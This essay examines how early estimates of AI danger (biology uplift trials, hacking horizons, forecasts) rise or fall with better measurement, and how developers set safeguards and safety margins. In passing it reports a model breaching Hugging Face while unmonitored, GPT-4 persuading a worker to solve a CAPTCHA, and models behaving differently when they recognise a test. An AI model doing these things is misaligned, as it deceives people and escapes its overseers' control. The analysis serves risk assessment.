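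The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice in the conversations. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions much better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had received the right advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% who completed it with the internet alone. This estimate is probably too high, because people who solved the puzzle despite bad advice were probably more careful than the rest, and so better at the lab work too. Even with better advice on this task, participants would still have to complete the third task, which only 18% of the AI group did.

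After the reanalysis, the trial's success rate is still 5.2%, and the finding that mid-2025 models gave novices little help still holds. But the best explanation for that result is now bad advice, which AI developers can fix and seem to have partly fixed already, so the forecast for newer models has changed too.

In a companion essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue more broadly against relying on inexperience as a barrier. They argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to describe skills of very different difficulty. Many thousands of students learn to handle basic equipment every year, and it takes them days or weeks. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, but they think the simplest routes to misuse may not require that skill.

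The trial partly supports them. In eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI, 55% of novices managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend on visual judgement and manual skill gained through practice. That was far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. The novices did much worse at the other two core tasks. They also had access to a laboratory, which made practice much easier than it would be for someone working in secret.

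SecureBio contributed to much of the more worrying evidence. Two of the MIT researchers were affiliated with it, it built the virology test, and its staff helped to write the reanalysis and the computer-based study described below. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, which include counts that others can check, but a group without a stake in the argument should try to replicate them.

### Novices at a computer

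*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on difficult questions and design problems, which they worked on at a computer rather than in a laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with the internet alone and just over 17% for those with AI, or about 3.5 times as high. The study describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, and other papers have repeated the figure, but it is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is large, and even the low end of the interval, an odds ratio of 2.63, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

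On SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the novices look somewhat better by comparison. On one long task, AI made no significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed much of the searching that AI would have helped with.

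The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices therefore missed much of what the models could offer, an elicitation gap that comes from how people use the models. If people learn to use AI better, uplift could rise even with the same models.

This study and Active Site's trial used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, so newer models cannot explain why the gain was large at a computer but small or absent in the laboratory. The two trials measured different kinds of work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for analysis on a computer than for physical work.

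The computer study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, while 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks, usually one each. Both groups knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### Trials in 2026

Amazon ran a much larger planning study on one of its own models before releasing it (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including 139 in the biology part. Some planned with the model from the start, some with the internet alone, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

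Amazon found no material uplift in biology, though experts judged 19% of the AI-assisted work they reviewed to be at least as good as expert instruction. The model could therefore sometimes give expert-level help without making the plans materially better overall. Of the four areas, only radiological weapons met Amazon's standard for uplift, so Amazon changed the model before release.

The study counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. A real gain of 8 points on a 100-point scale would therefore have been reported as "no material uplift". Still, with about 45 people in each biology group, the study is stronger evidence against a large effect than RAND's study of 15 teams. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores depend on experts' guesses about what would have worked.

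The newest novice trial provides much weaker evidence. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a test the company ran before releasing its open-weight model Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

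Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot support this, because it had no group working with the internet alone. The MIT class in 2023 had the same flaw, though its conclusion was alarming rather than reassuring. Reflection AI most needed to know whether Beam is more helpful than Kimi K3, and the trial gives some evidence that it is not, although each group had only ten people.

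The person who scored 56 may matter more than the medians. An attack needs to succeed only once, so a model that helps one novice in ten a lot and the rest not at all could be more dangerous than one that helps all ten slightly. Ten people are too few to show whether such a score occurs once in five attempts or once in a hundred, or whether that person would have done as well with a search engine.

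In the same report, Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions from SecureBio's virology test, while experts scored 21%. On another test about dangerous pathogens, all 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared scored at least 48%, against a human reference of 31%. In early 2025, most experts thought no model would match a top team of virologists until after 2030. By late 2026, anyone could download models that far outscored the typical expert on such questions, but most novices using two of them still could not write a plan that scored any points.

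AI seems to help people who already know some biology more than it helps novices, probably because the former ask better questions and can spot bad answers. In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial with biologists with doctorates. Their plans for a biological catastrophe scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference, although none of the plans was fully workable. There was a hint of the same pattern in OpenAI's 2024 study, where experts gained more than students.

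This affects which early estimates deserve attention. Most trials have studied novices, partly because there are so many of them, but most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled people. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

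### What a repeat trial would settle

Active Site has said it wants to repeat its trial. Running the same tasks with 2026 models would be the most direct test of the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis. If bad advice was the main obstacle, many more participants with AI should succeed at assembling DNA in the new trial. If they receive good advice and still fail, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of hands-on skill.

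The new trial would need enough people to detect the effect it is testing for. With about 76 people in each group, as before, it would almost certainly detect a rise from 5% to 25% in the share who complete all three core tasks. It would probably miss a rise from 5% to 10%. Detecting that rise four times out of five would take about 435 people per group. Forecasters expect only 7% of people with AI to succeed in 2026, and a trial of the old size could not distinguish that from no change. Even the optimistic rise in DNA assembly calculated above, from 18% to 32%, would reach statistical significance only about half the time in a trial of that size.

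Any improvement could also have two causes, since the models have improved and people have had another year to get used to AI. A third group using the 2025 models could separate these causes. If that group also did better than in 2025, some of the gain would come from more skilful users, and the first trial would have understated what the old models could do for a practised person. If only the people with new models improved, the 2025 result would still be a fair estimate for its time.

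Repeating the trial with novices would not measure the risk from trained people. Active Site suggests extending its method to doctoral students, who may be able to spot the wrong advice that misled novices. AI might help these students more than it helped novices, or less if they can already do the tasks without it.

Even with a precise measure of laboratory uplift, nobody would know how likely an attack is. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. One explanation is that almost nobody with the skill wants to use it this way, in which case making biologists slightly more skilled would change little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks instead that most people who want to kill on a large scale lack the ability,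 and that AI could supply it. Laboratory trials can measure how much ability AI supplies, but their volunteers have agreed to make something harmless, so the trials cannot show how many people would use that ability to attack.

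## Whether the errors usually run one way

Early estimates of new dangers have moved both up and down as evidence came in. These are some of the clearest revisions for diseases and for AI:

| Case | Early estimate | Later estimate | Direction | Main cause | Quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS, 2003 | 3% to 4% of patients die | 14% to 15% | Up | Better measurement | Harm |
| Swine flu, 2009 | 0.4% of infected people die (Mexico) | about 0.02% (19 countries) | Down | Mostly better measurement | Harm |
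| Covid-19, 2020 | 14% of hospital patients whose illness had ended | about 0.3% to 1% of everyone infected | Down | Changed question | Harm |
| Misuse of GPT-2 | Warning of mass misuse, no figure | Almost none found | Down | Better measurement | Harm |
| Persuasion by a small Llama model | about 6 points | about 9 points | Up | Better elicitation | Ability |
| AI persuasion on basic income | 0.36 standard deviations in one open conversation | 0.034 over eight weeks of stealth | Down | Changed question | Harm |
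| GPT-5's time horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | Up | Revised tasks | Ability |
| GPT-4's time horizon (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | Down | Revised tasks | Ability |
| GPT-4 Turbo on a hacking test | 0.05 out of 1 | 1.00 | Up | Better elicitation | Ability |
| Frontier time horizon in hacking | about 2 hours | about 14 hours | Up | Larger token budget | Ability |
| gpt-oss on hard hacking puzzles | Score as released | No clear gain from fine-tuning | None | Better elicitation | Ability |
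| AI-assisted attacks, November 2026 | No rise to match newly found flaws | Marked rise since September | Up | Later evidence, changed question | Harm |
| AI matching top virologists on a test | After 2030 | April 2025 | Up | Newer system | Ability |
| Novices in a biology laboratory | AI raises success from 12% to 27% | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it | Down | Better measurement | Uplift |
| Biology help outside the laboratory | No significant gain (2024) | Accuracy 5% without AI, 17% with it (2026) | Up | Newer systems, changed question | Uplift |

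Estimates of a model's ability may tend to rise as testing improves, while estimates of its practical effect (uplift and harm) may start too high. The best-known cases fit this pattern. Models appeared far better at hacking when testers gave them better tools and larger budgets, and GPT-2 did not produce the large volume of propaganda that OpenAI feared in 2019.

A simple count gives less support to the idea that the errors usually run one way. Of the seven estimates of AI's ability, five rose, one fell and one did not clearly move. If each of the six that moved was equally likely to rise or fall, at least five would rise by chance about 11% of the time. Of the five estimates of AI's practical effect, three fell and two rose, which shows no clear pattern.

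The hypothesis is better supported if we count only the cases where somebody measured the same thing more carefully, since only those can show that the early estimate was wrong. This excludes both cases where the estimate of practical effect rose, because the later biology study used newer models and different tasks, and the two statements about cyberattacks answered slightly different questions. In the two remaining cases, GPT-2 and the novices in the laboratory, the estimates fell.

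There is good reason to expect estimates of a model's abilities to rise, because a test score is usually a lower bound and better elicitation mostly raises it. The exceptions come from other kinds of correction. GPT-4's time horizon fell when METR revised its tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo's score on a second hacking test fell when Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut. Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking was a serious attempt at better elicitation, but it revealed almost no additional ability.

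Most of the early estimates of ability came from tests, whereas the warning about GPT-2 and the forecast about novices came from people's judgement before anyone had measured the effect. The errors may therefore run in different directions because guesses usually start too high and first measurements too low, rather than because ability and practical effect differ. One way to check this is to look at people's guesses about ability.

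### What forecasters expected of AI

Those guesses have mostly been too low. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to be settled. It gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in four areas of AI:

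| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who thinks many scores are possible must give each one a low probability, so a low probability is not always a mistake. But the models did better than the participants had expected in all four areas.

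Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, but only if the results were independent. Each depended on how quickly language models improved, so one misjudgement about that could explain every miss, and the four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The participants were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they did not underrate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both.

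The tournament results also don't show how to correct an estimate of catastrophic risk. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly. Someone who underestimated an AI's maths score has learned that AI is improving faster than they thought, but they still have to judge how much more dangerous that makes it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar verdict on AI progress after scoring 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

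In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most, yet models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open maths problem of Millennium Prize calibre. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

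Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% may reflect as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come just before very large ones. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

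These reasons concern the pace of future progress, not errors in measuring existing models, so the forecasting record is not further evidence of weak elicitation. It does rule out the idea that guesses generally start too high.

Todd's review also covers some practical effects, which do not fit the original hypothesis well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached a yearly rate of $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. None of these figures measures harm, where the evidence for overestimates is strongest.

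Some prominent forecasts ran too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an unusually fast path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. But the scenario was too low on revenue, putting the leading AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

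### Papers that test yesterday's models

Academic research may lead readers to underestimate AI for a simpler reason. Much of it tests old or cheap models. *Frontier Lag* audits 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. For each paper with enough information, it compares the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150.

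The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, papers still most often tested GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Only about one paper in six had tested the best model available.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Fewer than a fifth of the papers that the auditors could read in full stated when the tests took place. For the rest, the auditors assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap shrinks to 3.83 points if the tests were run a year before publication and grows to 14.84 if they were run at the time of publication. In the 746 papers that gave both a date and a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points.

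A paper about an old model can be accurate about that model but mislead readers who apply its findings to AI in general. According to the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts encourage this by drawing their conclusions about AI as a class, and such claims have become more common each year. A doctor who reads in 2026 that "AI" cannot diagnose a condition may be reading about a model that few people still use.

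The doctor may still be right to believe it, because a newer model might fail in the same way. The auditors reran none of the experiments, and they write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions had used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no significant difference. If old models were the main reason that researchers reported failures, the negative papers should have lagged more. A better model might still have changed conclusions of both kinds, but the result is evidence against the simple explanation that researchers find AI wanting because they test old models.

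Many papers also say little about elicitation. Of the full texts on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21% disclosed whether the researchers had turned this feature on. To illustrate how much such choices could matter, the audit gives an example in which a score on SWE-bench Verified falls from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine successive downgrades. But six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also switch to an older model, so the example cannot separate the effect of weak elicitation from that of using an older model.

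A comparison by AISI better separates the effect of newer models from the effect of more thorough testing. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly a sixfold increase. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by at most 59%. Larger budgets revealed ability that the smaller ones had missed, but most of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 results came from newer models rather than from flaws in the first test.

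### How far the comparison with outbreaks holds

Weak elicitation resembles delay bias. When a model is new, some of its abilities have not yet appeared in any test, just as some of the deaths in a growing outbreak have not yet happened. Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct either error. If the token budget is too small, running a hundred times as many tasks will make the score more precise, but it will still be too low.

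Both errors also grow when the outbreak or the technology moves faster. When an outbreak spreads faster, a larger share of the deaths is still to come. When AI improves faster, tests with a fixed token budget can miss more of what the models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually made better use of larger budgets on tests of software, maths and other subjects, as well as hacking.

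Publicizing striking successes more often than failures resembles ascertainment bias. Suppose a model succeeds at some alarming task 5% of the time, and people post every success online but only one in 20 failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, readers would see 50 successes and about 48 failures, and might think the model succeeds half the time. The story of GPT-4 persuading a worker to solve a CAPTCHA spread this way. The result was real, but it came from a series of tests in which the model was mostly ineffective.

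Doctors nearly always pay more attention to severe cases, but people share chatbots' absurd mistakes as eagerly as their triumphs, so publicity can make a model look stupid as well as dangerous. Nobody has a random sample of everything people attempt with AI, the equivalent of a blood survey for a disease, that would show which kind of story is more overrepresented.

Correcting the errors is also harder in AI than in epidemiology. Epidemiologists can estimate the usual delay between illness and death from past patients, then divide the early fatality rate by a known factor. The effect of better elicitation varies too much for this. It multiplied one hacking score by 20 and left another almost unchanged, and a tester does not know which result to expect from a new model. Delay bias also disappears with time, as the remaining patients recover or die, whereas an elicitation gap closes only if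 someone improves the elicitation.

The most serious problem with the comparison to disease is that what people can do with a model increases after its release. They keep building better tools around it, and with open weights they can train it further, so a low score in January and a high one in June can both be right for their dates. Studying a disease for longer doesn't make it deadlier and, if anything, helps doctors learn to treat it.

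Researchers also have much less time to correct an estimate of AI risk than an estimate of a disease's danger. In 2003, WHO had a good estimate of the SARS death rate about eight weeks after its first alert, and the correction still applied to the virus then making people ill. Active Site ran its biology trial in the summer of 2025. By the time researchers worked out how bad advice had misled the novices, in November 2026, newer models no longer made several of the mistakes. Diseases change as well, but AI companies replace their models within months, often before anyone has finished measuring the old ones.

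### A model of tests that lag behind

If systems improve faster than tests do, the error can grow even though no single test gets worse. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this mathematically. They place danger on a single scale, and take the estimate to be the highest level that any test detects. Each level has a sensitivity, r, which is higher when there are more or better tests for it. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level x is then

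P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from x up to the system's true level. For the estimate to end up at x or below, the tests must miss every sign of danger between x and the truth, and this becomes less likely as the distance or the sensitivity grows.

If sensitivity (r) is the same at every level, the average shortfall soon settles at about 1/r. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate stays about two levels too low, however dangerous the systems become. That error would be tolerable, because anyone who knew about it could add two levels to the estimate.

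The shortfall grows when testers have not yet built good tests for the higher levels. In one of the paper's examples, sensitivity is 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it. A system at level 6 then gets an average estimate of 4.1, and a system at level 10 gets 5.4. The true danger rises by four levels but the average estimate by only 1.3, so someone who watched only the estimates would think the danger was levelling off. With a capability threshold at level 5, there would be about a 41% chance that testers still had not noticed the crossing when systems reached level 10, compared with 8% if the tests had kept up.

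Bova and colleagues expect competition to produce such gaps. Companies racing to release a product have little time to develop tests for dangers that no system yet poses. Early funding can make the problem look smaller than it is, because tests for the lower levels work well and the shortfall stays small at first. The shortfall then grows suddenly once systems pass the last level that anyone prepared for.

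Something like this happened in hacking and software work, where the best models solved nearly all of the longest tasks that AISI and METR had. But the gap was easy to see, because a model that gets everything right is too capable for the test, and both organisations said they could no longer measure such models precisely. In the theoretical model, weak tests give a reassuring result without any such warning. The theoretical model therefore fits dangers that nobody has thought to test for, or that tests detect only by luck, better than it fits tests that have become too easy.

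Bova and colleagues leave false positives out of their model to keep the mathematics manageable, so its estimates can never exceed the truth. The model is therefore not evidence that early estimates are usually too low, and they acknowledge that real tests might overestimate the risk.

Errors in real tests sometimes run one way. Some models have seen the test questions in training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers do not track or disclose this. Scoring can also go wrong when another AI system marks the answers. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites research in which changing the judge changed the score for the same answers, and judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

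Generous elicitation can also inflate a score. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to the same task. In half of the runs, they told it after each answer whether it was correct, and stopped when it got one right. This feedback is realistic for hacking, where the target computer shows whether an attack has worked, but much too generous for a question whose answer nobody present knows. They also ran every task without the feedback, and the difference mattered most for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and for one of the software tests.

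Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it, which could move the result either way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that flaws like these create uncertainty about what a system can do, but do not prove that it has an undiscovered dangerous ability.

### Which revisions people hear about

The known revisions are a biased sample. A researcher who repeats a test and gets the same result has little to write about, and a large rise in a dangerous ability is bigger news than a fall. Suppose 100 tests are repeated, and 20 scores go up, 20 go down and 60 stay the same. If researchers publish four-fifths of the rises and one-fifth of the falls, readers will see 16 rises and 4 falls, and will conclude that early estimates are usually too low.

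People also choose which tests to repeat. Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's hacking tests because they thought the scores looked too low. Someone who repeats only the tests with low scores will mostly get higher ones, partly because the worst set-ups produce the lowest scores. High scores get some scrutiny too. For instance, METR's staff look for runs in which a model cheated. But these checks usually happen before publication, so the corrections don't appear as revisions.

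In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models whether or not the old figures looked wrong, which makes its update a useful check on whether errors usually run one way. Some estimates rose and others fell, mostly within the old margins of error, so the upward tendency was weaker than the well-known hacking results suggest. But METR changed its tasks rather than trying harder to bring out the models' abilities, so the update could not have uncovered much of an elicitation gap.

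The choice of which forecasts to count can even reverse the answer. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026, it had settled five of its 12 predictions and counted four as misses, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. All four overestimated AI. Todd looked mainly at surveys and forecasting panels and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Both could easily be right, because a prediction becomes famous partly by being extreme. A newspaper reader who remembers the famous ones will think AI is always overhyped.

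Many of the people who publish estimates have something to gain from them. A developer whose model tests below a capability threshold avoids having to add stronger safeguards. But a frightening estimate may also benefit the developer by making its product sound powerful, as sceptics suspected of Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview. Organisations that build tests or defences have more work if the danger is large. Critics of the industry can win attention by showing that a company hid a risk or invented one.

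Bova and colleagues worry most about pressure towards low estimates. A company close to a launch date may dismiss the first signs of danger as false alarms and design further tests to justify the dismissal. It may also report the risk only after adding safeguards, even though they are new and may not hold. These are plausible sources of error, but a motive is not enough to establish whether an estimate is wrong, or by how much.

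Finally, the cases overlap. Two of the 12 AI revisions in the opening table come from a single update by METR, SecureBio helped to produce two of the biology results that moved upwards, and versions of GPT-4 appear twice. Even if the 12 were independent, they would be too few. If early estimates of ability really rise three times out of four, researchers would need about 30 independent revisions, chosen without regard to their direction, to have a good chance of telling that apart from a coin toss. So far six estimates have moved, and people noticed most of them because they moved a long way.

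## Acting on an estimate that is likely to move

Developers and governments have to decide what to do about a danger before anyone has measured it well. Under the simplest rule, they should take a precaution if the probability of harm times the size of the harm exceeds the cost of the precaution. In other words, they should act if

p > C / L,

where p is the probability of harm if nobody acts, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss if the harm happens.

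In an invented example, a loss would be 100 and preventing it would cost 5, so the threshold for acting is a 5% probability. If the first estimate is 2%, the expected loss is only 2, and the precaution costs more than it saves. But if similar estimates have tripled on average after further testing, the corrected probability is 6%, the expected loss is 6, and the precaution is worth its cost.

A record of false alarms can reverse the answer. If half of the similar estimates tripled and the other half fell to zero because the danger did not exist, their average later value is 3%, again below the threshold. Someone who remembered only the dangers that proved real would take the precaution and, on these numbers, waste money.

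A correction like this is easy to misuse. A larger token budget raised the frontier hacking horizon sevenfold, but that does not make a damaging attack seven times as likely. The biology forecasters thought a tenfold rise in novices' laboratory success would make a large outbreak only about four times as likely. If the tester has already added a margin, tripling the estimate counts the same error twice. If the precaution would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%, so even an estimate of 6% is too low to justify it.

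A revised estimate changes the decision only if the old and new estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and often they don't. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.5%, and both 2% and 6% would justify acting.

### Waiting for better evidence

Whether to wait for a better estimate depends on what people can undo later. Suppose a developer has released a closed model, and the 6% risk is spread evenly over the coming year. A trial due in three months will show that the risk is either 20% or zero. The chance of the 20% result must then be 30%, since 30% of 20% is 6%. Safeguards cost 5 for a full year, prevent all the harm, and can start or stop at any time.

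| Choice | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| No safeguards all year | 6.0 |
| Safeguards all year | 5.0 |
| Wait for the trial, add safeguards if it goes badly | 2.6 |
| Add safeguards now, remove them if the trial is reassuring | 2.4 |

Both flexible choices cost about half as much as the fixed ones. Adding safeguards now is slightly better than waiting, because three months of safeguards cost 1.25, while three months without them carry an expected loss of 1.5. At the original estimate of 2%, that expected loss would be only 0.5, so waiting would be better.

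A developer cannot add safeguards to an open-weight model after releasing it. Suppose the estimated risk is 2%, because there is a 10% chance that the trial will reveal a 20% risk. Releasing the model immediately has an expected loss of 2. Delaying for three months might mean a loss of 1, and cancelling the release after a bad result might add a loss of 5, so the expected loss from delaying is 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.5. The developer should delay and run the trial, even though 2% is well below the 5% threshold.

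### Safeguards switched on early

In May 2025, Anthropic took roughly the last choice in the table. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that Anthropic had not yet established was well below that threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing the safeguards while its newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. It then released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards on, before determining whether that model needed them.

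The safeguards included classifiers, smaller models that read users' questions and the model's answers. They block a narrow class of weapons-related information. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's parameters. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need long enough to copy the large parameter file for somebody to notice. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* acknowledges that the classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and says the company may remove or adjust the protections if further tests show Opus 4 is below the threshold.

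OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the new product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High in biology as a precaution. One biology test suggested that ChatGPT Agent was more capable than o3, though ten questions are too few to be sure. ChatGPT Agent got 4 of the 10 right and o3 got 1.5, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised OpenAI's decision in *Risky Business* and said other developers should do the same.

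The laboratory trial later found that models from mid-2025 gave novices little help. This does not make either decision a mistake, because neither company had the result at the time, both could relax the safeguards later, and the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's small chance of success.

OpenAI took a precaution in August 2026, and further evidence followed within weeks. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, its highest threshold for hacking capability. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the lower High threshold, and during development as well for Critical models. It therefore paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

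OpenAI kept testing. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of the problems might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was Critical. The precautions were already in place when the estimate rose, which happened because OpenAI had measured the same model better.

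A month earlier the company had made the opposite error. OpenAI ran the model that broke into Hugging Face in July without monitoring because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost, so a developer will be tempted to skip it whenever an early estimate is low. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't have to judge each model separately.

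### How wide a safety margin should be

A developer can also prepare for drift by setting its threshold below the level that worries it. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that passed one test would probably still be safe at the next. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first planned to test versions fine-tuned for dangerous abilities after every doubling of effective compute.

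Critics thought the gap between Anthropic's tests might be too long. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* pointed out that one important ability, learning from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so a model's risk could conceivably change within a threefold increase. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that thresholds also need a margin because people online will get more out of a model after release than its testers did, however skilled the testers are.

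Safety margins can become too wide to be useful. Suppose a developer considers a hacking horizon of 10 hours dangerous and needs six months to build safeguards. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they will grow about 2.4-fold in those six months, so the developer has to start work when a model's measured horizon reaches about 4 hours. If the test also used a small token budget, and a larger one could raise the result sevenfold, the developer has to start at about 35 minutes. Both allowances are reasonable, but together they cut the threshold by a factor of 17. Many models that pose no danger would cross this lower threshold, and staff might stop taking it seriously. Spending more on elicitation is often better than adding a wide margin, because it reduces the uncertainty that the margin has to cover.

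Companies' policies are vague about how to allow for estimates that are likely to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate them, but gives no number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies in the most detailed independent review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

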